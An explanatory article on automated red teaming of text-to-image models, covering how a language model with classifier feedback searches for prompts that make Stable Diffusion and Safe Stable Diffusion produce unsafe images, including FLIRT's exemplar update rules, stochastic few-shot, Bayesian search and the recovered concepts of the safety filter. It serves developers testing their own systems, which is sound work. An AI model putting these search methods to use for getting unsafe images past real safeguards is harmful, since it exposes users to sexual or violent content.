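# Feedback-loop prompt search against text-to-image models: which examples to keep, and what each choice costs

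## How a language model searches for prompts that yield unsafe images

Feedback-loop prompt search is a method for testing text-to-image models, which generate images from written descriptions called prompts. A language model, the red LM, writes prompts for the model under test, the target. An image safety classifier then estimates whether each resulting image is unsafe. A prompt that led to an unsafe image can become an exemplar, which the red LM receives as an example of what to write next. People write the first few exemplars, called seed prompts, and the rest of the search is automated. Developers use this method for red teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its failures before users do.

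*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search, built at Amazon and run against five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The main design choice was the update rule, which determines whether a successful prompt enters the short list of exemplars and which older one it replaces. The percentages used to compare update rules depend on how the target, the red LM and the classifiers behave.

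### One prompt, many images

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise. At each of around 50 steps, the model estimates the noise, guided by the prompt, and subtracts a little of it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved these steps into a compressed representation of the image, where they take much less computation. Different starting noise gives a different image, so the same prompt can yield a safe image on one run and an unsafe one on the next. *SPOT* (2026) represents a prompt as a probability distribution over images and defines the prompt's risk as the expected unsafety score under that distribution.

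An image filter can give different verdicts on images generated from the same prompt. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) ran one harmless prompt, about a well-known politician at a swimming pool, with fifteen random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise, unrelated to seed prompts). Stable Diffusion's filter blocked eight of the images and let seven through.

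Fixing the prompt and random seed may not be enough to reproduce an image. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, kept both constant for six image models and compared images generated alone with those generated in a batch. Batching changed nearly every image, although repeating a run exactly always reproduced its output. The changes were small for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, but altered the structure of the picture for Emu3.5. A developer who wants to reproduce a failure therefore has to record the batch and the hardware along with the prompt and the seed.

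Chance variation mostly averages out over large samples. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained one image model five times and generated 10,000 images from each copy with five generation seeds; the share of unsafe images had a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points. A single image is much weaker evidence about a prompt. In a feedback loop, a prompt that yields an unsafe image by chance early on can enter the exemplar list, and later prompts then imitate it.

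### Searching from the outside

The method treats the target as a black box. The tester submits inputs and observes outputs, with no access to the target's weights or internal calculations. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot under the same restriction in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Because the method needs no internal access, it can be used on almost any system, including one that a developer can reach only through a public interface. However, the tester cannot calculate which change to a prompt would make the output worse, and has to find out by trying. Perez and colleagues also preferred fluent text to the output of gradient-based search, which uses a model's internals and often produces nonsensical strings of characters, because failures on well-formed language are closer to what users will meet.

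The red LM gets better at this through in-context learning, without any training. Its input is an instruction followed by a few exemplars, and it continues the pattern with another prompt like them. In the main FLIRT experiments, the red LM was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and its input contained four exemplars. The red LM picks each word at random from the more likely candidates, so the same exemplars can lead to different prompts or to the same prompt several times.

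The red LM's weights stay fixed throughout the search. Perez and colleagues retrained their red LM in some experiments, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In another, called stochastic few-shot, they varied only the exemplars, drawing them from a fixed pool with a preference for high classifier scores. When the weights are fixed, the exemplar list holds everything learned during the search, so a prompt removed from the list no longer influences later prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues define the list as ordered because they assume that the order of exemplars affects in-context learning, though they report no separate test of this.

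### The targets

The most basic target in the FLIRT experiments is Stable Diffusion v1-4. Its developers trained it on over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs scraped from the web and left in the images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate.

The other four targets are strengths of Safe Stable Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, made by changing the denoising step and leaving the weights alone. Ordinary guidance combines two noise estimates, *u* without any text and *p* with the prompt, into *u* + *s*(*p* − *u*), where *s* sets how strongly the prompt counts. The safe version computes a third estimate, *h*, from a text that lists unwanted concepts such as violence and nudity, and subtracts a correction:

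*u* + *s*(*p* − *u* − *γ*), with *γ* = *μ*(*h* − *u*)

The factor *μ* is zero wherever *p* − *h* reaches a threshold λ, so the correction acts only on those parts of the image representation that are heading towards the unwanted concepts. A higher λ widens its reach, a larger safety scale strengthens it, and a shorter warm-up makes it start earlier, before the composition has settled. (The three stronger settings also add momentum, which builds up a correction that keeps pointing the same way.)

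| Target | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Images classified as inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | none | none | none | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

The last column comes from I2P, a test set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users of Stable Diffusion, with ten images per prompt. They estimate that their classifiers' false-positive rate is roughly the 9% in the Max row. Much of that 9% may therefore be classifier error, and small differences near the bottom of the scale mean little.

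Stable Diffusion also ships with a filter that checks images after they are generated. The filter uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to convert each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its content. If the embedding is too close to any of 17 stored concepts, the filter blacks out the image. The developers published these concepts only as numbers, but Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind them and found that all 17 concern sexual content or nudity, so the filter doesn't screen for violence or gore. Mehrabi and colleagues ran the main FLIRT experiments with the filter off and a separate test with it on.

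### The classifiers that supply the feedback

FLIRT runs two classifiers on each image and counts the image as unsafe if either one flags it. One of them, Q16, covers a broad range of unsafe content. It is named after Question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any content "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16 by prompt-tuning, which means they left CLIP unchanged and learned short text-like inputs that separate acceptable from unacceptable images. Their examples came from a database of 2,941 images with human moral ratings. They labeled images with a mean rating below 2.5 on a five-point scale as inappropriate and used those above 3.5 as counterexamples. The best version reached 96.3% accuracy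 in cross-validation on that database.

That accuracy was measured on photographs with clear moral ratings, excluding neutral ones, and may not hold for generated images. Q16 is also deliberately conservative: its makers meant it to flag everything potentially inappropriate in a dataset for a person to review, but nobody reviews the images in an automated search. Images that merely look grim can therefore count as successes. Because a success can become an exemplar, these errors may steer the search as well as inflate its score.

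Q16 performs poorly on pornography because its training images contain little or no explicit nudity. notAI-tech's *NudeNet* package fills this gap with a classifier that returns the probability that an image is sexually explicit, and a separate detector that locates and labels body parts. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and allowed otherwise provocative images. Mehrabi and colleagues followed a similar set-up and reported a threshold of 0.5 for all their classifiers, labelling an image unsafe if its probability was higher.

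The target models and Q16 date from 2022, and researchers were already using NudeNet by then. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) presents a detector that significantly outperforms existing ones in its own tests. *InGuard* (2026) used a large vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to judge images from five newer models and found that risky prompts produced risky images in 21.6% to 94.0% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of risk. It also found that sexual prompts an earlier project had optimised against early Stable Diffusion versions still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time on the five newer models. The weakness therefore persists in newer models, but FLIRT's exact percentages apply only to the models and classifiers it used.

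### Attack success

Attack success is the share of generated prompts whose images the classifiers judge unsafe. FLIRT generates one image per prompt, so this is also the share of images judged unsafe. Other projects generate several images per prompt and count them in different ways. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) scores a prompt by the proportion of its ten images that a classifier flags. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which still uses Q16, also reports a rate that counts a prompt as unsafe if at least one of its ten images is flagged.

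The way successes are counted can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of method does. If each image generated from a prompt has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the expected success rate is 20%, whether it is measured on one image or averaged over ten. If the prompt counts as a success when at least one of ten images is unsafe, the probability of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Rates from different papers are comparable only when successes are counted the same way.

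### Diversity

No single percentage captures how varied a set of prompts is. Four measures are common in this work, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique share | The exact wording of all generated prompts | Paraphrase: one changed word makes a new prompt |
| Self-BLEU | Short word sequences that a prompt shares with others in the set | The same idea in different words |
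| ROUGE-L overlap with the seeds | The longest series of words, in order, that a prompt shares with its nearest seed prompt | Repetition among the generated prompts themselves |
| Embedding similarity within the exemplar list | Numerical representations of meaning, pair by pair | Every generated prompt that is not on the list |

FLIRT's main measure of diversity is unique share, the percentage of generated prompts that are not repeats. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU. They compared each test question with 1,000 others and kept the highest overlap, so a lower value meant more variety. They acknowledge BLEU's known limits and report similar results with other metrics. Mehrabi and colleagues used ROUGE-L to check whether the search had moved away from its human-written seed prompts. This check doesn't detect repetition, since a thousand copies of one new prompt would all have low overlap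 with the seeds. FLIRT uses embedding similarity mainly as something to optimise. The search can favour exemplar lists whose pairs differ in meaning, and a list of four exemplars has six pairs.

All four measures use only text, so they don't detect when two prompts with little in common produce nearly the same picture.

Suppose a red LM writes ten prompts and eight of them yield unsafe images, for an attack success rate of 80%. One of the successful prompts occurs five times, another twice and a third once, while the two unsuccessful prompts each occur once. The run therefore contains five different prompts, a unique share of 50%, and only three of them reveal a weakness. The repeats show that the first prompt yields unsafe images reliably, since it did so in all five attempts, but they reveal no new weakness. A second run with ten different prompts and four successes has half the attack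 success rate, but it finds four different prompts that yield unsafe images instead of three.

The two published percentages are not enough to work out how many distinct prompts succeeded. The same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, so a run of ten prompts with 80% success and a 50% unique share may contain three, four or five distinct successful prompts. If two of those differ by a single word, there are fewer real findings, but the unique share doesn't change.

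Perez and colleagues saw something similar. Their most aggressive reinforcement-learning run drew offensive replies from the chatbot more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for questions written without exemplars. But 78% of the run's questions contained the same word, because the red LM had converged on one hypothetical scenario that worked. They kept sampling until they had enough unique questions, so the share of unique questions would have been 100% throughout.

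### Prompt toxicity

Prompt toxicity describes only the text of the prompt, regardless of the image it produces. Mehrabi and colleagues measure it with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, and report the percentage of generated prompts that score above 0.5. The score reflects offensive wording more than subject matter, so a prompt that describes a disturbing scene in neutral terms can score low.

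Developers care about low-toxicity prompts because the defence that takes the least compute is a text filter that rejects offensive prompts before an image is generated. A search that finds only offensive prompts mostly finds cases this filter would block. Optimizing a search for success can make its prompts more offensive. In the chatbot experiments, the methods that drew offensive replies most often also tended to write more offensive questions. Up to 19% of questions were offensive under reinforcement learning, compared with 2.3% when the model wrote questions without exemplars.

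Inoffensive prompts also matter because they can produce unsafe images for users who never meant to see any. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts are toxic by the Perspective score, so a filter for toxic wording would have let nearly all of them through. Yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from the full set counted as inappropriate, and Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how toxic a prompt is and how inappropriate its images are. They gathered the prompts by searching an image gallery for terms like "violence" and "nudity", so the 39% is not an estimate for everyday use.

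## Choosing examples by classifier score, 2022 to mid-2023

In their 2022 chatbot experiments, Perez and colleagues compared attack success, diversity and the offensiveness of the prompts. They used the same language model, Gopher, as red LM and as target, with a hand-written introduction that made it act as a chatbot. To judge the replies, they trained a smaller Gopher model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. This model gave each reply a probability *r* of being offensive.

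### Four ways to write test questions

Zero-shot generation does not use *r*. The red LM receives the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and writes the first question. Perez and colleagues repeated this until they had half a million different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) received an offensive reply.

Stochastic few-shot (SFS) fills the first five places of the list with questions from that pool, and the red LM writes the sixth. The sampler draws a question *x*, whose reply was *y*, with probability

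*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *T*), with *T* = 0.1

The lower the temperature *T*, the more the sampler favors questions whose replies scored high. If two questions' replies scored 0.9 and 0.5, their weights at *T* = 0.1 are e⁹ ≈ 8,103 and e⁵ ≈ 148, so the sampler is about 55 times as likely to draw the first. If the pool held only these two, it would draw the first 98% of the time. At *T* = 1, it would be only about 1.5 times as likely to draw the first as the second.

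The preference has to be strong because successful questions are rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 18,444 successful questions all scored 0.9 and the other 481,556 all scored 0.1. At *T* = 0.1, 99% of the draws would be successful questions. At *T* = 1, only 8% would be, and the exemplars would look much like a random sample of the pool.

For supervised fine-tuning, Perez and colleagues trained the red LM on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions, kept the rest for validation, and stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety.

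Reinforcement learning starts from that fine-tuned model and rewards it with −log(1 − *r*) for each question, where *r* is the classifier score. This reward is 0.7 at a score of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so it keeps growing as the score approaches 1. Without a constraint, such training tends to collapse onto a single question that works. A penalty with weight *α* limits how far the red LM drifts from the fine-tuned model, and lowering *α* raises the reward but makes the questions less diverse.

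For comparison, the experiment included 2,598 questions that paid human adversaries wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The evaluation used the same number of questions from each method. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied questions.

| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| SFS, *T* = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
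| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

SFS doubled the success rate of zero-shot generation with little loss of diversity. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well (the difference of one percentage point is within sampling error for 2,598 questions), but its questions were more alike. The human-written questions were both more successful and more diverse than those from supervised fine-tuning. Among the other methods, more success always came with less diversity.

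The sharpest change came when *α* fell from 0.4 to 0.35. Success doubled, and Self-BLEU rose from 51.8 to 79.3. The share of offensive questions stopped rising at around 19%, probably because the run with *α* = 0.3 converged on a single hypothetical scenario that isn't offensive in itself.

### Why successful exemplars make prompts more offensive

Perez and colleagues also counted how often inoffensive questions drew offensive replies. In the zero-shot pool, 3.1% of all questions were inoffensive and succeeded, while about 0.6% were offensive and succeeded. Roughly one in six successful questions was offensive, compared with one in 43 of all questions. A sampler that selects successful questions more often will therefore pick offensive ones far more often than their share of the pool. The red LM then imitates them without being instructed to write offensive questions.

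Even so, inoffensive questions accounted for about half of SFS's gain over zero-shot generation. The overall success rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, and the share from inoffensive questions rose from 3.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Among the human-written questions, inoffensive ones accounted for 3.1 of 11.7 points. A text filter that blocked every offensive question would therefore leave SFS with two thirds of its successes and the human testers with about a quarter of theirs.

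Lowering the temperature makes this trade-off worse. In a second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter red LM, Perez and colleagues lowered *T* from 1 to 0.001. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, and offensive questions from 6.8% to 36.1%, about the level of the human-written set. The trade-off was worst between 0.1 and 0.001, where offensive replies rose by 3.6 percentage points and offensive questions by 20.

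Diversity hardly changed, with Self-BLEU between 32.8 and 33.7 at all four temperatures, close to the 32.5 of zero-shot generation with the same red LM. The size of the pool is a likely reason. With 500,000 questions to choose from, even a very selective sampler may find many different high-scoring ones, and it draws five new exemplars for each new question. A search that keeps only four exemplars has far fewer to draw from.

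### The limits of a pool filled once

SFS takes all its exemplars from the zero-shot stage, so a question that the red LM writes later cannot become an exemplar, however well it works. The method can move the red LM towards the best of the original questions, but it can't use the resulting questions to move it further. If zero-shot generation rarely covers a subject, SFS will also have few exemplars on it, even if the target is weak in that area.

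Each weight also rests on a single reply, so a question that succeeded by chance keeps its high weight for the whole run.

SFS also requires a lot of computation up front, because the target has to answer every question in the pool before the sampler can assign any weights. Perez and colleagues point out that a developer's own testers are limited only by computing power, whereas outside users often face rate limits. Even for developers, half a million replies take a lot of computation, and images usually take longer to generate than short replies. SFS still became the standard baseline for later work, including the FLIRT experiments.

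### A prompt pool that grows over ten rounds

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, extended SFS by returning newly written prompts to the pool. They mainly studied whether a language model produces less undesirable text if it receives feedback on such text from the start of training, and they used the search to test how well the resulting models held up against an adversary. The targets were small models with 124 million parameters. The undesirable outputs were offensive text, personal information, and code that breaks Python's official style guide.

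The search starts from a pool of existing prompts. For offensive text these came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, and for the other two tasks the researchers wrote them by hand. Each round then has three steps:

1. The target writes 512 completions for each new prompt *a*. An automatic scorer rates them, and their average is the prompt's score *u*(*a*).
2. The sampler draws four prompts from the pool, with weights proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)/*β*).
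3. The red LM, OpenAI's InstructGPT, receives an instruction and these four exemplars. It writes 20 new prompts independently of one another, and all of them join the pool.

Korbak and colleagues ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task. Every new prompt enters the pool, whether or not it succeeds, and stays there. The score only determines how often a prompt is used as an exemplar, so one from the first round can be used again in the tenth.

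Averaging over 512 completions per prompt largely removes the problem of lucky successes, and testing 20 prompts this way takes 10,240 completions per round. That is manageable for a very small text model, but an image generator would have to produce 10,240 images per round for the same precision.

The constant *β* has the same function as *T*. For offensive text, the score is a probability, and *β* was 0.1, as in SFS. For personal information, the score is the number of detected items per character, and even the best prompts that Korbak and colleagues list scored below 0.06. At *β* = 0.1, scoring 0.01 higher would have increased a prompt's weight by only about 10%. They set *β* to 0.001, where the same difference multiplies the weight by 22,000. A temperature that works with one classifier may therefore have almost no effect with another whose scores cover a narrower range.

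The search kept finding higher-scoring prompts against every model trained with feedback, with no clear plateau after ten rounds. The training still made a large difference. On personal information, the search needed ten rounds against a model trained with feedback throughout to reach the score it reached after one round against a model that had received feedback only at the end. Korbak and colleagues had chosen the number of exemplars and of new prompts per round to work best against the conventionally trained model, so a search tuned to the other models might have done better against them.

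They tracked average and best scores but not the diversity of the prompts. Their lists of the best prompts suggest that the search sometimes converged on similar prompts. Against the conventionally trained model, the three best prompts for offensive text were versions of one insult. Against one of the models trained with feedback, the three best prompts for personal information were nearly identical lists of placeholder email addresses. Three prompts per model are weak evidence, and similar prompts will get similar scores. But a rising average score doesn't show whether the search has found many weaknesses or the same one repeatedly.

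### Bayesian red teaming

In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (May 2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to try to reduce the number of times a tester has to run the target. This is a standard technique for functions that take a lot of time or compute to evaluate. It fits a lightweight statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. Here the function is *f*(*u*), the classifier's score for the target's output on a prompt *u*. The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which predicts *f* for untested prompts from the results for prompts with similar embeddings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

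The formal goal is to find as many successful prompts as possible within a fixed number of queries, while their Self-BLEU stays at or below a limit *D*. The search approximates this by looking for the prompt that maximizes

*f*(*u*) − *λ* · Self-BLEU(successful prompts so far, plus *u*)

The second term depends only on text, so the tester can calculate it without running the target, and only *f* needs a prediction. Before the run, the tester sets *D*, the acceptable level of repetition as measured by Self-BLEU. During the run, the weight *λ* automatically rises by 1% when Self-BLEU exceeds *D* and falls by about 1% when Self-BLEU is more than one point below *D*.

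A run begins with 50 random prompts from a fixed pool and continues in batches of ten. For each batch, the search picks ten of the 200 most promising candidates, choosing ones whose predictions aren't closely correlated because testing near-copies together would waste queries. The standard version submits prompts from the pool unchanged, while an editing version replaces up to three words in each prompt. A language model proposes substitutes with the same part of speech, and a second Gaussian process predicts which edit will score highest.

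### The Stable Diffusion experiment

For the image experiment, Lee and colleagues used OPT-66B, an open language model, to generate a pool of 79,072 prompts. They gave it nine instructions to write descriptions of images, photos or pictures, and none of the instructions mentioned unsafe content. The target was Stable Diffusion v1-4. Its safety filter served as the classifier, with a score based on how far an image's embedding exceeded the threshold for one of the filter's 17 concepts. Each method could test 5,000 prompts, and the figures are averages over three runs with *D* = 53.

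| Method | Where its prompts come from | Attack success | Self-BLEU of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Pool, unchanged | 5.5% | 53.1 |
| Bayesian, standard | Pool, unchanged | 27.6% | 52.4 |
| SFS | Red LM with exemplars | 6.5% | 55.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Retrained red LM | 47.9% | 71.1 |
| Bayesian, editing | Pool, up to three words replaced | 71.3% | 52.5 |

(These Self-BLEU values come from random sets of 100 successful prompts and count sequences of at most two words, so they aren't comparable with the chatbot figures from 2022.)

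The random result implies that roughly 4,400 prompts in the pool would trigger the filter. The standard Bayesian search found about 1,380 of them with 5,000 images, while random choice found about 280. Supervised fine-tuning succeeded more often, but its prompts were much less diverse, as in the chatbot experiments. The editing version had the highest success rate and kept Self-BLEU below the limit.

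That last result is less decisive than it looks, because the edits replace at most three words in sentences that already differ from one another. A few explicit substitutes, reused across prompts, could account for many of the successes without raising Self-BLEU much. Lee and colleagues report no measure of prompt toxicity for the image experiment, so a developer can't tell how many of the edited prompts a text filter would have blocked.

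Their chatbot experiments suggest that the number could be large. They repeated the search against BlenderBot, an open chatbot with 3 billion parameters, but excluded offensive prompts. The success rate of the strongest Bayesian version fell from 41.2% to 15.6% with one pool and from 45.0% to 21.2% with another.

SFS did barely better than random choice, even though it first needed about 84,000 images to cover the entire pool. The temperature is one possible explanation. Lee and colleagues kept *T* at 0.1, but the filter's score comes from differences between similarity values and isn't a probability. If an unsafe image scores only 0.05 higher than a safe one, its prompt gets 1.6 times the weight, and the exemplars are close to a random sample. The red LM was also small, with 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison may therefore understate what SFS can achieve with images.

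The choice of classifier also narrows what counts as success. The filter covers only sexual content, so a violent image would count as a failure of the search. Every success is an image that the filter would have blacked out in normal use, so the experiment measures how often Stable Diffusion generates such images, not how often they get past the filter.

To see whether the search had exploited the classifier's mistakes, Lee and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 500 test cases per method from one set of chatbot results. The workers confirmed 58.5% of the classifier's successes for the editing version of the Bayesian search, compared with 38.2% for SFS and 28.1% for supervised fine-tuning. The Bayesian search was therefore no worse than the baselines, but the workers still rejected about four in ten of its successes. Lee and colleagues did no such check for images.

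### Selecting prompts and writing new ones

The standard Bayesian search can find only prompts already in the pool. Editing lets it change up to three words of a prompt, but most of the original sentence remains. A red LM with exemplars can write a prompt with a new subject and structure. If the search adds that prompt to the pool, as Korbak and colleagues' does, later prompts can build on it.

The Gaussian process learns from failures, because a safe image lowers the predicted score of similar prompts and so steers the search elsewhere. Exemplars chosen for high scores, by contrast, give the red LM little information about what didn't work. The Gaussian process in Lee and colleagues' experiments also used up to 1,000 past results at a time, whereas the red LM received five exemplars in SFS and four in the growing pool. The standard version of the Gaussian process search removes each prompt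 from the candidates after testing it, so it never repeats a prompt and its unique share is 100% by design.

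## The 2023 feedback loop and its four update rules

FLIRT, which Mehrabi and colleagues released in 2023 and published at EMNLP in 2024, can use a prompt that the red LM has just written as an exemplar for the next ones. Korbak and colleagues do the same with a growing pool of prompts, but FLIRT keeps a list of only four. Each time a new prompt succeeds, FLIRT therefore needs a rule for which older prompt to replace, if any.

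### One iteration

The exemplar list starts with four seed prompts. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The red LM receives an instruction followed by the four exemplars and writes one new prompt.
2. The target generates one image from it.
3. Q16 and NudeNet each estimate the probability that the image is unsafe.
4. If neither probability is above 0.5, the attempt has failed and the list stays the same.
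5. If at least one of them is, the new prompt is a success. The update rule then decides whether it enters the list and which exemplar leaves.

A run lasted 1,000 iterations, so it produced 1,000 prompts and 1,000 images. (The rules that use scores also need an image for each seed prompt.)

Only successful prompts can enter the list, so after ten failures in a row, the red LM gets the same input for the eleventh time, and only random sampling can produce a different prompt. The input contains four prompts but no classifier scores, so nothing in it distinguishes a prompt that barely passed the threshold from one that both classifiers flagged with near certainty.

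### The set-up

Mehrabi and colleagues wrote three sets of four seed prompts, each with its own one-sentence instruction. The subjects draw on the seven categories in *Safe Latent Diffusion*: sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment, hate, illegal activity and shocking content. The first set describes the intended images in detail. The second covers similar subjects in short, general phrases, because the team had noticed that the safer target models responded differently to detailed and brief descriptions. The third uses new scenes to check that the results didn't depend on the first two sets.

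The main experiments used GPT-Neo as the red LM, and a repeat used BLOOM (3 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 billion). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The search kept the 50 most likely tokens (top-k 50), narrowed these to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95% (top-p 0.95), and drew the next token at random from that group.

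These settings remove unlikely words that would make a sentence incoherent, but they can also encourage repetition. Suppose the exemplars are so similar that the red LM, while copying one, gives each correct next token a probability of 96%. Sampling from all tokens would reproduce a 20-token prompt exactly in 44% of attempts (0.96²⁰). With top-p at 0.95, only the correct token can be sampled at each step, so the red LM copies the prompt every time. Near-identical exemplars can therefore make the search repeat one prompt, even though the sampling is nominally random.

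### Four rules applied to one list

Suppose the list contains the exemplars A, B, C and D, in order of entry. Each exemplar's score is the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities for its image, so it lies between 0 and 2. A scores 0.9, B 1.4, C 0.6 and D 1.1. The red LM now generates a successful new prompt, N, which scores 1.0.

| Update rule | List after N | Sum of scores | What happens to the seed prompts over a run |
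|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | B, C, D, N | 4.1 | All four are gone after four successes |
| LIFO | A, B, C, N | 3.9 | Three stay until the end |
| Scoring rule | A, B, N, D | 4.4 | Each stays until it scores lowest and a better prompt arrives |
| Scoring-LIFO | A, B, C, D | 4.0 | Three stay until the end |

FIFO treats the list as a queue, so N joins the end and A leaves, even though A scores higher than C. It is the simplest way to let the search build on its own successes, and every success influences the next prompts, however weak it was. Mehrabi and colleagues saw a drawback in losing the seed prompts, which people wrote to express what the test should look for. Once these are gone, later prompts may drift from that intent and succeed less often.

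If half of all prompts succeed, the seeds are gone after about eight iterations, and the red LM imitates only its own output for the remaining 992. FIFO also doesn't check for duplicates, so if the red LM writes the same successful prompt four times before anything else succeeds, the list consists of four copies of it. The search can leave that state only if the red LM writes a different prompt that makes the target produce an unsafe image. Whether a run falls into such a state depends partly on luck, which may be one reason FIFO's results differ so much between targets.

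LIFO addresses this drift by treating the list as a stack. N replaces D, the top entry, and the three exemplars below it never change. Those three are always human-written seed prompts from the start of the run, which keeps the new prompts close to the tester's intent. LIFO can't end up with four copies of one prompt unless the seeds themselves are copies.

Under LIFO, each success stays in the list only until the next one replaces it, so after hundreds of successes the list still contains just one prompt that the search has found. The seeds therefore matter more than under the other rules that replace exemplars. If a tester writes three poor seeds, they affect all 1,000 iterations. Mehrabi and colleagues themselves criticized LIFO for ignoring how effective, varied or offensive the prompts are, and they proposed the scoring rule to account for all three.

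### The scoring rule

The scoring rule rates whole lists. Let *X* be a list of *m* exemplars. The tester chooses objectives *O*₁ to *O*ₙ and a weight *λ* for each, and the list's score is the weighted sum

Score(*X*) = *λ*₁*O*₁(*X*) + … + *λ*ₙ*O*ₙ(*X*)

When a new prompt succeeds, there are *m* + 1 candidates for the next list: the current one, and the *m* lists in which the new prompt has taken the place of one exemplar. The search continues with the candidate that has the highest score:

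next list = argmax Score(*X*) over the *m* + 1 candidates

A successful prompt enters the list only if it raises the total, because keeping the current list is one of the options. Mehrabi and colleagues defined three objectives. In the formulas below, *G*(*x*) is the image the target generates from prompt *x*, and Sim is the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings, which is 1 for identical prompts.

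- Attack success: *O*(*X*) = Σ [NudeNet(*G*(*x*)) + Q16(*G*(*x*))], summed over all exemplars *x*
- Diversity: *O*(*X*) = Σ [1 − Sim(*x*, *y*)], summed over all pairs of exemplars *x* and *y*
- Low toxicity: *O*(*X*) = Σ [1 − Toxicity(*x*)], summed over all exemplars *x*, with toxicity scores from the Perspective API

With attack success as the only objective, the current list in the example scores 4.0. The score becomes 4.1 if N replaces A, 3.6 if it replaces B, 4.4 if it replaces C and 3.9 if it replaces D. Replacing C is the best choice, as the table shows.

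Because the rule adds the two probabilities, an image that one classifier flags with certainty scores 1 if the other gives it a probability of 0, while an image that both flag can score up to 2. The rule may therefore favor prompts that produce both violence and sexual content over prompts that produce only one. The sum can also rank a failure above a success. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05 make a success with a score of 0.6, like C, whereas 0.45 and 0.45 make a failure with a score of 0.9.

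Under this rule, the total score of the list can only rise, and the score a new prompt needs to enter the list rises with it. A successful prompt had to score above 0.6 to replace C, but once N is in the list, the next one must score above 0.9 to replace A. After a while, the red LM may write no prompts that score high enough, and the list stops changing. From then on, the red LM writes every new prompt from the same input, and repeats accumulate.

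Here, one lucky image can keep a weak prompt among the examples for a long time. A prompt whose images score 1.6 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise averages 0.43. If its single test gives 1.6 and the search stores that score, the prompt ranks above B and is almost impossible to replace. FIFO would drop it after four more successes and LIFO after one.

### When it is enough to compare scores one by one

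Mehrabi and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best list. The greedy one scores each exemplar separately and replaces the lowest-scoring one if the new prompt scores higher. The general one builds all *m* + 1 lists and scores each as a whole.

The greedy algorithm is sufficient when every objective is a sum over individual exemplars, as attack success and low toxicity are. Replacing an exemplar then changes the total by the new prompt's score minus the old one's, so replacing the lowest-scoring exemplar gives the highest total of any replacement.

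Counting low toxicity can change which exemplar scores lowest. Mehrabi and colleagues gave attack success a weight of 1 and low toxicity a weight of 0.5. Suppose A has a toxicity of 0.9 and all the other prompts, including N, have 0.1. A's combined score is then 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and C's is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. N scores 1.45 and replaces A, although A's image scored higher than C's. Low toxicity can add at most half a point, while attack success can add up to two. An extremely offensive prompt with an attack score of 1.6 would therefore outrank a harmless-sounding one with 1.0.

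Diversity is measured between pairs of prompts, so a single exemplar has no diversity score and the search has to compare whole lists. Suppose N and B have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The four original exemplars form six pairs that each contribute 0.8, for a total of 4.8. If N replaces any exemplar other than B, one of the six pairs contributes only 0.1, and the total falls to 4.1.

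| Candidate list | Attack success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (no change) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| N, B, C, D | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| A, N, C, D | 3.6 | 4.8 |
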